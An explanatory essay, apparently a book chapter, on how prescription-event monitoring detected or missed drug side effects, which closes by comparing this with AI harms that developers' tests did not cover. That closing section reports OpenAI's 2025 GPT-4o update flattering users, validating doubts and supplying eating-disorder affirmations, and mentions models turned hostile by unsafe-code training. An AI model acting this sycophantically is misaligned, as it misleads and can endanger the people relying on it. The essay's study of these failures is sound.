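For its first 12 years the form also included an example, which began "A broken leg is an EVENT." It added that if fractures turned out to be more common with the drug, the cause might be low blood pressure, an effect on the brain or a change in the bones. It was a good example, because a doctor whose patient has fallen downstairs has no reason to think about tablets. But if the tablets made the patient dizzy, the fall was a drug reaction, and nobody may discover this until a few hundred falls have been reported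 to a central file.

Doctors could also report a suspected reaction as an event. In 1994 the unit revised the form to ask specifically whether the doctor suspected the drug, and removed the example of a broken leg.

Sending the form to the family doctor was suited to a disease like practolol's, because the specialists all wrote back to that doctor. The doctor could copy the rash, dry eyes and deafness from the notes even without seeing any connection.

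But the form could not record what was missing from the notes. A patient who bought ointment for a scaly elbow and never mentioned it would have been recorded as having no events. So would a patient who complained of gritty eyes at the end of a consultation about angina, if the doctor did not write it down. The forms therefore still depended on doctors' judgement, but doctors only had to decide what was worth noting, which is much easier than deciding what caused it.

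Each form came in two halves. The upper half had the patient's name and address, and the doctor was supposed to tear it off and keep it. The lower half identified the patient only by a reference number, but many doctors sent back both halves. The lower half also had questions about why the patient had needed the drug, whether it had worked, and when the patient had started and stopped it. From late 1982 the form had separate columns for events during and after treatment.

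### Turning notes into numbers

Doctors describe the same complaint in many ways, so the unit kept a dictionary of standard terms, which had 1,197 entries by March 1992. Staff grouped many related terms. Dyspepsia, for example, covered heartburn, gastritis and five other terms, and "respiratory tract infection" covered 27. Grouping made it less likely that staff would miss an excess of sore eyes, for instance, because the reports were split among several headings.

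The coders also had rules to avoid counting the same thing twice. If a patient had the same event several times, they entered only the first. If the doctor gave a diagnosis, they left out the symptoms that went with it. They entered "nausea and vomiting" as vomiting. The rules are sensible, but the result still depended on how much the doctor knew. Coders might enter one patient's dry eyes as a symptom, but enter the same problem under a diagnosis for a patient who had seen a specialist.

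When an event looked important, the unit could write to the doctor again. For years it did so for every patient who had died. With the doctor's permission, it could borrow the dead patient's complete notes and, if necessary, get a copy of the death entry. The work was slow and expensive, and the unit later suspended it for lack of resources.

### More common than what?

A count of events means little without something to compare it with. Kay (1983), who ran a monitoring organisation for the Royal College of General Practitioners, wanted researchers to record all events and compare them with those in a matched group. He accepted that randomisation and blinding were unsuitable because the aim was to study drugs as doctors normally used them. This made biases unavoidable, and the results needed careful interpretation.

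Inman had proposed a similar comparison in 1981. He planned to match each new drug with an older one for the same illness, and to compare people who had recently started either. The unit tried this with Indocid, an established arthritis drug, but did not separate new users from long-term ones, some of whom had been taking it for 20 years. Their doctors complained about having to go through decades of notes, and the forms recorded far fewer events than those for the newer drugs. One likely reason is that anyone who had reacted badly to Indocid would have stopped taking it long before, so almost any new drug would have looked harmful by comparison. After that the unit gave up on matched controls.

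The unit also tried comparing each patient's time on the drug with the time after stopping it. Patients taking slow-release indomethacin (the drug in Indocid) had 71 headaches per 1,000 patient-years during treatment and 20 afterwards. This difference doesn't show that the drug caused headaches, because people visit their doctor less often once treatment ends, so doctors record fewer events of every kind. Patients who never stopped the drug also had no later period to compare. The unit abandoned this method as well.

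By the early 1990s it had settled on a comparison between the first month of treatment and the next five. Many drug reactions start within days or weeks, whereas events that have nothing to do with the drug should happen at much the same rate throughout. The unit calculated two monthly rates per 1,000 patients:

T1 = 1,000 × N₁ / D₁

T2 = 1,000 × (N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅ + N₆) / (D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆)

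Here N₁ is the number of patients who had the event in the first month, and D₁ is the average number of patients whose doctors were still following them during that month. The terms for the other months are defined in the same way. The calculation included patients who had stopped taking the drug, because people who stop early tend to differ from those who continue, and excluding them would have meant comparing two different groups.

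If the drug has no effect, T1 divided by T2 should be close to one. As a rule of thumb, Inman treated a ratio of 3 or more as a strong signal and a ratio between 2.5 and 3 as a weak one, provided that T1 was at least one per 1,000. He based these thresholds on experience with drugs whose side effects doctors already knew, not on theory.

### Headache and cough on lisinopril

Lisinopril is a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. The unit picked out patients who started it between June 1988 and March 1989, and received usable forms for 12,438 of them. These are four of the side effects that doctors already knew about, with figures from Kubota's thesis:

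| Event | Patients in month 1 | Patients in months 2 to 6 | T1 | T2 | T1/T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 72 | 65 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Headache | 179 | 172 | 14.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Rash | 34 | 72 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Cough | 169 | 450 | 13.6 | about 9 | 1.5 |

In the first month, 179 patients had a headache, out of an average of 12,432 under observation, or 14.4 per 1,000. Over the next five months, 172 more did, in roughly 51,000 patient-months, or 3.4 per 1,000 a month. The ratio, calculated from the unrounded rates, is 4.3, so headache easily passes Inman's test, as does nausea.

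Cough was almost as common as headache in the first month, but it hardly fell afterwards. Its ratio of 1.5 is well below 2.5, so anyone using Inman's rule alone would have missed it. Lisinopril does cause coughing, but the cough often begins several months into treatment, so the cases are not concentrated at the start.

Kubota therefore added a statistical test. The ratio takes no account of how many patients lie behind it, and a modest difference between two large numbers can be stronger evidence than a big difference between two small ones. He used what statisticians call a likelihood ratio test, but a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer:

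z = ln(T1/T2) / √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂₋₆)

where N₂₋₆ is the total for months two to six. For cough, z comes to about 4.8. Kubota counted an event as a signal if chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 1,000 times, which corresponds to a z of about 3.3. Cough clears that easily. Headache, with a z of more than 13, would have cleared almost any threshold.

Rash fails both tests, with a ratio of 1.9 and a z of about 3.1, just short of the threshold, although it was a known side effect of lisinopril. Rashes have many causes, and Kubota found that their rate in later months was about one per 1,000 for most of the drugs he examined. A drug has to cause a fair number of rashes in the first month before they are noticeable above that background rate.

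Lisinopril had 21 events that counted as signals, 13 by both methods, five by the statistical test alone and three by the ratio alone. Some may well have been false alarms. Chest pain and swelling were on the list, for example, but people take lisinopril for heart disease, which causes both. Doctors also tend to start a new drug when a patient's illness is getting worse, so symptoms of the illness can cluster in the first month of treatment.

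Kubota calls the comparison "a guidepost but not a proof". It reduces more than 1,000 possible events to about 20, which a few researchers can examine properly. They can check whether each event went away when patients stopped the drug, whether it came back if they took the drug again, and whether it was as common with other drugs.

### Would it have caught practolol?

Practolol would have been a much harder case, because the disease usually took so long to appear. If the forms covered just the first six months, most cases would not have appeared on them at all. T1 and T2 would both have shown roughly the ordinary rate of eye complaints, and the ratio would have been about one. (Two of the 12 Danish patients did react within a month, and if many users had done the same, T1 would have gone up.)

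Suppose, more favourably, that the harm starts earlier. Let 10,000 patients take practolol and another 10,000 a different beta-blocker, and let two in every 1,000 have an eye complaint each month whatever they take. Practolol adds nothing for three months and then two more per 1,000 every month. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to try several comparisons on the same data:

| Comparison | Eye complaints | Ratio of rates | z |
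|---|---|---|---|
| Practolol, month 1 against months 2 to 6 | 20 against 160 | 0.63 | −2.0 |
| Practolol, months 1 to 3 against months 4 to 12 | 60 against 360 | 0.50 | −5.0 |
| Practolol against the other drug, 6 months | 180 against 120 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Practolol against the other drug, 12 months | 420 against 240 | 1.75 | 6.9 |

The unit's standard comparison gives a ratio below one for eye complaints. Someone scanning the list for ratios above 2.5 would have had no reason to look at them, even though practolol had caused a third of the eye complaints in the first six months. The statistical test can also detect unusually low ratios, but with only 20 complaints in the first month, the result falls well short of Kubota's threshold.

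Kubota knew about this weakness. The unit had seen very few late reactions, so nobody knew how well its method would detect them. He suggested comparing months one to three with months four to twelve, which would have worked very well on the invented figures. A real rise might be harder to see, because doctors watch patients closely when a drug is new to them and record less as time goes on. This lowers the rates recorded later and could hide part of a slow increase.

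The comparison with another drug gives a clear result in both periods without anyone having to guess when the harm begins. For practolol, the obvious comparison drug was propranolol. But many people had been taking propranolol for years by 1970, so the unit would have had to find new users or repeat the mistake it made with Indocid. Inman's 1981 plan used propranolol as its example, warning against comparing patients on a new beta-blocker with people who might have taken propranolol for ten years or more.

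Even new users would have differed somewhat, since more of those on practolol would have had asthma, which often comes with itchy eyes. To allow for this, the unit would have needed to know who had asthma, but the green form had no systematic question about other illnesses. Kubota wanted to add one.

Later versions of the method partly achieved this. According to *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan*, the British scheme evolved into "modified" prescription-event monitoring, and researchers used similar methods in New Zealand and Japan. The Japanese version ran from 1997 to 2004. The article recommends collecting information about patients at the start of treatment and following a comparison group at the same time, which is close to what Inman wanted in 1981.

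Sclerosing peritonitis was too rare to detect by comparing rates. At one reported case per 3,800 years of treatment, 10,000 patients followed for a year might have produced two or three cases. But the unit paid special attention to serious events that were often due to drugs, such as the failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells, and a single case could be enough to prompt further enquiries. A surgeon's letter about a bowel wrapped in white tissue might also have prompted enquiries, if the patient fell ill before the form went out. The illness that began 18 months after one woman stopped practolol would have come too late to be recorded on the form.

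The unit usually needed about two years from a drug's launch to collect its forms. For practolol that would have meant mid-1972, or later, since relatively few people took it at first. Even a result a year later would have come before the letter of June 1974. But the forms would have had to cover at least the first year of treatment, preferably the first two, and somebody would have had to compare practolol with another drug.

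## Does event monitoring find harms that nobody suspected?

Event monitoring has found a few harms that nobody suspected, but they were mild. Kubota concluded in 1996 that the method had mostly strengthened or tested suspicions that doctors had already raised elsewhere. This record is rather disappointing, given that Inman set up the scheme because of practolol, but it isn't damning. Trials and yellow cards usually pick up the more common reactions before the first green forms come back, and there may not have been another practolol among the drugs that his unit followed.

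### What the screen caught and what it missed

Kubota tried out the comparison between the first month of treatment and the next five on 24 drugs, each with at least 6,000 patients. To judge the results he used the March 1996 edition of the British National Formulary, the standard handbook for prescribers. Across the 24 drugs, 389 events stood out, either by the ratio of the two rates or by his statistical test:

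| Probable explanation | Events |
|---|---|
| Side effect listed in the formulary | 193 |
| Side effect described elsewhere, or closely related to a known one | 57 |
| Side effect that event monitoring found first | 3 |
| The illness that the patient was taking the drug for | 72 |
| Doctor had written only "side effect" or similar | 11 |
| Unexplained | 53 |

About two-thirds of these alarms were right, and between a fifth and a third were probably false, which is respectable for a rough first screen. For example, the antihistamines cetirizine and loratadine both set off a false alarm for conjunctivitis, probably because people take them for hay fever, which inflames the eyes.

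The three discoveries were abnormal dreams with nabumetone (an arthritis drug), breast pain in women taking famotidine (which reduces stomach acid) and vaginal thrush with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. By 1996, the formulary listed none of these effects.

The screen missed far more known side effects than it caught. Kubota excluded doubtful ones and those that only a laboratory test would reveal, which left 835 entries, and the screen flagged 192 of them, or 23 per cent. Most of the others were too rare. The screen caught every side effect that more than 1.8 per cent of patients had in the first six months. It caught about half of those with a rate of around 0.5 per cent and missed most of those at 0.1 per cent. Inman had hoped to detect harms that affected more than one patient in 1,000, and on this evidence the screen fell well short of that.

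Of the 835, 385 were already in the formulary when the unit studied the drug, and 450 were added later. The later ones are the better test, because fewer of the doctors who filled in the forms can have known about them. The screen flagged 46 of the later ones, about 10 per cent, and 146 of the earlier ones, or 38 per cent. The later ones were probably rarer on the whole, and doctors may also be more careful to record a complaint they have read about.

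Kubota took the 46 as a sign that event monitoring could detect reactions before doctors widely accepted them. That seems fair, but he could use the 1996 formulary to check which alarms were genuine. Someone in Southampton at the time of the studies would have had about 240 alarms that were not in the formulary of the day, and fewer than one in five would later enter it.

Any benchmark of this kind also can't include a side effect that nobody has discovered, and it may include too few late ones. Every side effect above the 1.8 per cent mark was more frequent in the first month than afterwards, and Kubota inferred that common late reactions are exceptional. Perhaps they are, but doctors are also least likely to connect a late reaction with a drug, so fewer of them would have been listed in the formulary.

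### Checking other people's suspicions

The unit strongly influenced the withdrawal of terodiline, a drug for urinary incontinence, but the suspicion came from outside the unit. In 1991 doctors described a patient on terodiline who had developed torsades de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm. A family doctor could hardly have reported this on a green form, because the diagnosis requires a recording of the heart's electrical activity during an attack. So the unit looked for what a doctor without a recording might have reported instead, such as fainting, confusion, strokes, falls and fractures. The rates were several times higher with terodiline than with nabumetone, which the unit had followed at about the same time. The unit published the comparison as a letter, and within days the manufacturers withdrew terodiline.

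This closely resembles the broken-leg example that the unit used to print on its forms. The terodiline forms recorded falls and fractures, but nobody connected them with a heart problem until prompted by a report about one patient.

The comparison was also weaker than its effect suggests. Nabumetone is for arthritis, while terodiline was for incontinence, and some of the conditions that cause incontinence can also make people faint or fall. Kubota pointed out that the terodiline group had nearly three times the rate of urinary infections, which shows how different the two groups were to begin with.

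More often the unit cleared a drug. In 1973 the Committee on Safety of Medicines had suggested, based on yellow cards, that one form of the antibiotic erythromycin, the estolate, might carry up to 20 times the usual risk of jaundice. In 1982 the unit asked doctors about patients who had taken either the estolate or another form, the stearate. It received replies about 3,314 patients on the estolate and 4,095 on the stearate. Eight patients on the estolate and six on the stearate had developed jaundice, but the antibiotic was a possible cause in only three of them, all on the stearate. By the rule of three, finding no cases possibly caused by the estolate among 3,314 patients means that it probably caused jaundice in fewer than one patient in 1,100.

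Large groups without randomisation are well suited to this kind of reassurance. If hardly anyone on a drug has jaundice, it matters little whether the two groups of patients were alike. If many do, the cause might be the illness or the choice of patients rather than the drug, and investigators have to work out which.

### The cough that the forms failed to show

Lisinopril is one of the ACE inhibitors, drugs that cause a dry cough in roughly 5 to 20 per cent of patients. The first of them, captopril, came into use in the late 1970s. Two papers described the cough in 1982 and another in 1983, but most doctors did not accept the connection until the mid-1980s, when a letter from Japan prompted similar reports from Australia, Canada, France and Britain.

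Meanwhile, in 1985 and 1986, the Southampton unit was studying more than 15,000 patients on enalapril, the second ACE inhibitor to reach Britain. If only 5 per cent developed the cough, more than 750 people would have had it. Yet the cough did not stand out, even when Kubota later compared the first month with the next five.

Kubota, Kubota and colleagues (1996), in *ACE-inhibitor-induced cough, an adverse drug reaction unrecognised for several years*, went back to the original forms to find out why the cough had been missed. Doctors had under-reported coughs because they are common and rarely serious, and the recorded rate was not strikingly different from the rate with other drugs. As with lisinopril, the cough tended to start late, and heart failure, which these drugs treat, can also cause a cough. Doctors had misjudged the cough in their own patients for much the same reasons.

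When the unit studied three later ACE inhibitors, after the publicity, doctors recorded cough about three times as often. They had probably learned to ask about cough and write it down, since the newer drugs are unlikely to have been three times as irritating. Suspicion evidently affects what doctors write in the notes as well as what they report on yellow cards. This is a serious problem for open event recording, which was meant to work without the doctor's suspicion.

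The best evidence in the enalapril forms that the drug caused cough was that the cough became less frequent after patients stopped taking it. Publicity could explain why doctors recorded more coughs in a later study, but not this fall. Inman also knew of four patients whose cough had come back when they took enalapril or captopril again. Some of the fall may only reflect fewer visits to the doctor once treatment ended, the flaw that made the unit give up such comparisons. But that is less likely when a doctor has noted that a particular patient's cough went away after the tablets were stopped. Kubota wanted the unit to code such remarks systematically.

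### Benoxaprofen

Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, was one of the first two drugs that the unit followed, and regulators suspended it in the middle of the study. According to Abraham's *Opren/Oraflex*, Eli Lilly released the drug as Opren to British hospitals in April 1980 and to family doctors that August or September, and American doctors could prescribe it from May 1982. The British authorities suspended it on 4 August 1982, and Lilly had withdrawn it worldwide by the next day.

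The first green forms had gone out only that January, when benoxaprofen had already been in general use for well over a year. According to Teeling Smith, a quarter of a million people in Britain had taken it by the end of its first year. By the middle of 1982 the figure was 500,000. The Committee on Safety of Medicines had received 3,500 reports. Most concerned photosensitivity, an excessive skin reaction to sunlight that was already a known side effect, but they also included 61 deaths.

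A ministerial answer in Hansard from June 1982 breaks down some of the deaths by the reaction the doctor had reported. Seventeen involved the stomach or gut, four the blood, three the skin, two the liver and two the kidneys. Medical journals had described eight more deaths, all from liver or kidney failure. That was twice as many as doctors had reported on yellow cards for these two organs, which caused the most alarm. Nearly all the patients were elderly, and many were taking other medicines.

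The green forms measured benoxaprofen's sunlight reaction very well, but this side effect was already well known. Doctors recorded 109 cases per 1,000 patient-years while patients were taking the drug and 2 per 1,000 afterwards. With four other arthritis drugs, the rate never exceeded 5 per 1,000.

The forms would probably not have revealed the deaths. Sixty-one deaths among 500,000 users is about one in 8,200. If half of the roughly 7,000 forms the unit had received were for benoxaprofen, the expected number of such deaths was 0.4, and there was about a 65 per cent chance of seeing none. Even if doctors had reported only a fifth of the deaths to the committee, the unit could have expected only about two. Elderly people with arthritis die of many things, so two deaths would have meant little unless somebody looked closely at the livers and kidneys.

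A single practice had even less chance of noticing. Newrick and Bainton (1987), in *Benoxaprofen‐adverse reactions and monitoring in general practice*, searched the records of a group practice with 6,495 patients for benoxaprofen's entire time on the market. They found 172 patients who had taken the drug, 25 of whom had a recorded adverse reaction, none serious. About one prescription in five was missing from the notes. Inman's unit avoided this gap by using the pricing authority's list, but it still depended on the same kind of notes for the events.

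### Which anecdotes turn out to be true?

Anecdotes had usually given doctors the first warning of adverse reactions. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, wanted trials to record events so that the warning would come earlier. He was doubtful about following groups of users after a drug's release. For the 18 important reactions he had traced, he thought most such studies would have needed more than 100,000 people.

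Kubota replied that at least three of the 18 were not so rare. Two were practolol's effects on the eyes and the skin. The third was subacute myelo-optico-neuropathy, a nerve disease caused by clioquinol, a medicine for the gut. It struck thousands of people in Japan around 1970, but almost no doctor there worked out the cause from seeing patients. The crucial clue was a green pigment in some patients' urine and faeces, and a green fur on their tongues, in which chemists found the drug. Nobody could have planned for this clue, which was neither an anecdote in the usual sense nor a comparison of rates.

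If anecdotes usually come first, regulators need to judge how far to trust them. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, collected 52 first reports that had appeared in four leading medical journals in 1963 and followed them up 18 years later. Five were deliberate studies and 47 were anecdotal. Of the anecdotal reports, 28 had been convincing from the start, because the reaction came on immediately, appeared at the site where the drug was given, returned when the patient took the drug again, or followed from what doctors already knew about the drug.

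The other 19 reports needed checking, and later work confirmed seven of them. So about three-quarters of all the anecdotal reports were right, but up to two-thirds of those that needed checking may have been false alarms. Venning avoided calling the 12 unconfirmed reports false. Seven of them concerned blood disorders so rare that a second case might never have reached a journal, and another concerned hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill, which would take a large study to settle.

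One of the seven confirmed reports concerned heart attacks in women on the pill. Nobody verified it for seven years, and doctors didn't generally accept it for 13. Event monitoring could be most useful for reports like this, since a file of several thousand users can quickly show whether an anecdote is worth taking seriously. By Venning's criteria, the 1974 letter about practolol would probably have counted as convincing immediately, because it described several cases of something very unusual. However, his study provides no evidence about harms that nobody suspected, because those never became anecdotes.

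### How many suspicions reach the regulator?

Researchers also used the green forms to measure how often doctors report the reactions they do suspect. *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed ("black triangle") drugs* (Martin, Kapoor and colleagues, 1998) covered ten new drugs that carried a black triangle on their product literature. The triangle means that doctors should send a yellow card for any suspected reaction, however minor. Doctors had described 3,045 suspected reactions in 2,034 patients on the green forms, and said they had sent yellow cards for 275 of those reactions, or 9 per cent.

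| Suspected reaction | On green forms | Also on a yellow card |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, not in the product information | 81 | 26 (32%) |
| Serious, already in the product information | 64 | 7 (11%) |
| Minor, already in the product information | 1,443 | 94 (6.5%) |

Doctors therefore selected fairly sensibly, reporting most often when a reaction was both serious and new. But two-thirds of such reactions still never reached the committee. The true reporting rate may be even lower, because doctors who return green forms are probably at least as likely as others to send yellow cards.

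In the formula for the number of yellow cards, r is the share of suspicions that doctors report, and s is the share of cases in which they suspect the drug. This study measured r but could not measure s, because all 3,045 reactions were ones that a doctor had already blamed on a medicine. If s is one in 20 and r is 9 per cent, the committee receives a report of roughly one case in 220.

### A syndrome without a code

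The unit's dictionary of events had separate entries for dry eye, sore eye, conjunctivitis, psoriasis, rash and deafness. Stevens–Johnson syndrome had its own entry because it already had a name. A patient with practolol's syndrome would have added one to the totals for several entries, and checking those totals one at a time, as Kubota's screen did, would not have shown that the events occurred in the same patient.

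An invented example shows how counting each complaint separately can hide a harm. Suppose that in a year 2 per cent of 10,000 patients have an eye complaint and 3 per cent have a rash, and that the two are unrelated. Then 200 people have eye complaints, 300 have rashes and only six have both. Now suppose the drug gives both to 30 people who would otherwise have had neither. Eye complaints rise to 230 and rashes to 330, which could easily be mistaken for chance or the effect of a slightly different group of patients, but the number of people with both rises from six to 36.

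It would therefore make sense to look for unusual combinations of complaints in the same patient, and the green forms allowed this because each covered one person. But 1,197 dictionary entries make more than 700,000 possible pairs, and searching them all would produce many false alarms. Complaints also cluster for ordinary reasons, such as asthma, so even without any drug, more than six patients would have both complaints. The specialists of 1974 needed far fewer patients because they could see that the scarring was peculiar.

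Once a syndrome has a name, regulators can search for it by calculating what share of the reports about a drug mention it and comparing that with the share for other drugs. In 2026 an analysis of Japanese reports flagged "oculomucocutaneous syndrome" in this way for cefuroxime, an antibiotic. This does not establish that cefuroxime causes the syndrome that practolol caused. When a term is rare, a few reports can produce a large ratio, and doctors may use the name for any reaction that affects the eyes, mouth and skin together. Some patients may also have received the antibiotic for a fever and sore throat that were already the first symptoms of the reaction.

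### From paper forms to electronic records

Doctors did not return four in ten of the green forms. The forms also had no standard question about other medicines, and the pricing authority had no record of what people bought for themselves. If a patient on a new arthritis drug also took aspirin from the chemist's and bled from the stomach, the form might show only the new drug. People who buy a medicine without a prescription never get on to the list.

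Electronic records can fill some of these gaps, as the dispute over the antidepressant fluoxetine showed. In 1990 a report described six patients who had become suicidal or violent while taking it. The Southampton unit was already monitoring the drug and added questions about the last 4,000 or so patients. It found no sign that they had become more violent or self-destructive, but it had no comparable figures for the older antidepressants.

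Researchers used a large database of British family doctors' records to compare suicides among patients on ten antidepressants. The rate ranged from 4.7 per 10,000 patients on lofepramine to 19 on fluoxetine. The excess on fluoxetine shrank when the researchers left out people who had felt suicidal before or had tried more than one antidepressant. They concluded that doctors had probably been giving fluoxetine to patients who were already at higher risk. The green forms did not collect enough of each patient's history for a similar check. But these researchers, too, were testing a suspicion that someone else had raised.

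That database later became the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, under the UK medicines regulator, and the yellow card scheme has continued alongside it. According to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* (2023), people can report online or through a mobile app, drug companies have a legal duty to report, and the black triangle still marks products under additional monitoring. Patients could not send in cards about practolol, but they can now report side effects themselves. They may mention symptoms that a doctor would leave out, such as gritty eyes, though they still have to suspect the medicine before they report it.

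Electronic records should be better than green forms at revealing a syndrome that has no name yet. They cover far more people, and no forms can go missing. Researchers can also compare a drug's users with new users of an older drug, or search for unusual combinations of complaints. But the records contain only what a doctor thought worth entering, usually under a code from a fixed list. The cough caused by enalapril could have been just as hard to find in electronic records, because many doctors in 1985 did not write it down.

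## Which AI harms have appeared outside the categories that developers tested?

At least two harms from AI chatbots reached the public before their developer had a launch test for them. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering and agreeable that its developer, OpenAI, withdrew the update within days. Some people have also developed delusions while using chatbots or become emotionally dependent on them, although how often the chatbot is the cause is uncertain. People had warned of both harms beforehand, so neither was as unexpected as practolol's eye disease. Researchers were surprised to discover that training a model to write unsafe code can make it hostile in general, but they discovered this before any known injury.

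### What developers test for

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce useful replies by processing huge amounts of text. The biggest developers publish policies listing the severe dangers they check for in new models: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The European Commission published a similar list in July 2025, in a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the EU's AI law.

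| List | Assessed risk domains |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| EU code | The same four kinds of weapon; loss of human control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

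A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind merged its separate domains for misalignment and AI research in April 2026, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses which dangers to track. A danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The relevant AI capability must be measurable. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

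These are reasonable rules for deciding which catastrophes to spend effort on, but they exclude many harms. Nobody can measure a model's capacity for a harm that hasn't been identified yet. Practolol itself would have been a borderline case, since its recorded deaths and permanent injuries might not have added up to OpenAI's "thousands". The previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a similar limitation, since it derived its danger levels from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

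The lists also differ on whether to include influence over people's minds. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories on 15 April 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed solutions from society at large. It still banned political manipulation and continued to study the emotional effects of its products. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its list that September. A representative told Axios that the company had developed tests for it, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

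Even that domain may not cover a chatbot that flatters its users, because Google DeepMind's definition concerns people who misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A chatbot can agree with a user's bad idea because its training rewarded agreement, without anyone misusing it.

Developers also run many tests unrelated to catastrophe. Anthropic points to its usage rules and its research on social effects for risks outside its scaling policy. OpenAI's routine tests have become extensive, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report from October, covers false statements, health advice, mental health, users under 18 and attempts to talk the model out of its rules. A harm outside the severe-risk domains can therefore still have its own test, but in April 2025 excessive agreeableness was outside those domains and had no test.

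### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing another update to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024. OpenAI later described the updated model as sycophantic. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

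OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by experts | Whether the model responded helpfully and appropriately | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Included no launch test for sycophancy |
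| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the update |

An A/B test, much like a randomised trial, gives the new version to some users and compares them with people on the old one. OpenAI's test of this update had a serious flaw. It measured users' approval, which was part of the problem because people often approve of being agreed with. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely, whereas a larger trial of practolol would have been more likely to include someone with sore eyes.

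The expert testers noticed that something was wrong, although their instructions did not mention sycophancy and some of them worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI responded very quickly by the standards of medicine. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By its own account, OpenAI recognised the problem about three days after the launch began, whereas practolol had been on sale for four years before ICI's first warning.

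OpenAI could act quickly partly because the problem was visible in the model's replies. Anyone could read a fawning reply, save it and show it to other people. OpenAI could also replace the model for everyone at once. It was harder for patients taking practolol to compare symptoms such as dry eyes that came on after 18 months.

### Why the model changed

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those with high scores. The score combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

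A small example shows how this can change behaviour. Suppose the total score is

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

where w is the weight given to approval. An honest reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.1, the honest reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If w is 0.4, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The switch happens when w passes one-third, although neither reply has changed and most of the score still comes from the main signal. (All these figures are invented.)

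In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but together seemed to have weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

It is fairly certain that the update caused the change in behaviour, because the flattery increased with the new version and OpenAI removed it by going back to the old one. It is less certain which part of the training was responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects.

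The evidence that the update injured anyone is weak. In one widely repeated exchange, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* takes from Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. That reply could be dangerous to someone who was really starving, but this user was testing ChatGPT. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which gives a rough denominator for a rate of harm. But OpenAI published no count of the people who had received harmful replies or acted on them.

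OpenAI missed sycophancy mainly because its launch tests did not cover this known risk. Researchers at Anthropic had shown in October 2023 that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred such answers to correct ones. OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged the behaviour, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Testing for it was neither unethical nor especially expensive. The failure is therefore less forgivable than practolol's, though it was also much easier to repair.

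OpenAI added sycophancy to its launch tests and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also said it would announce subtle updates. It had not publicised the April update and had expected people to notice little difference. Users who don't know a product has changed have less reason to suspect it when they feel different after using it.

### A warning about delusions

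The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard foresaw a more serious danger in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch. In an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he asked whether chatbots might cause delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them) in people prone to psychosis. He thought that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, even though the user knows it isn't one, and that this contradiction might feed delusions in vulnerable people. So might the mystery of how the program works. One of his examples was a patient believing that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on them through the chatbot.

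Østergaard invented these examples because he did not yet have patients to describe. Press reports of such cases became common only in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. In May, *Rolling Stone* described people whose relatives had long conversations with ChatGPT and came to believe that they had a divine mission or had learned the secrets of the universe. In June, *The New York Times* reported on a Manhattan accountant who had become convinced that he was living in a false reality.

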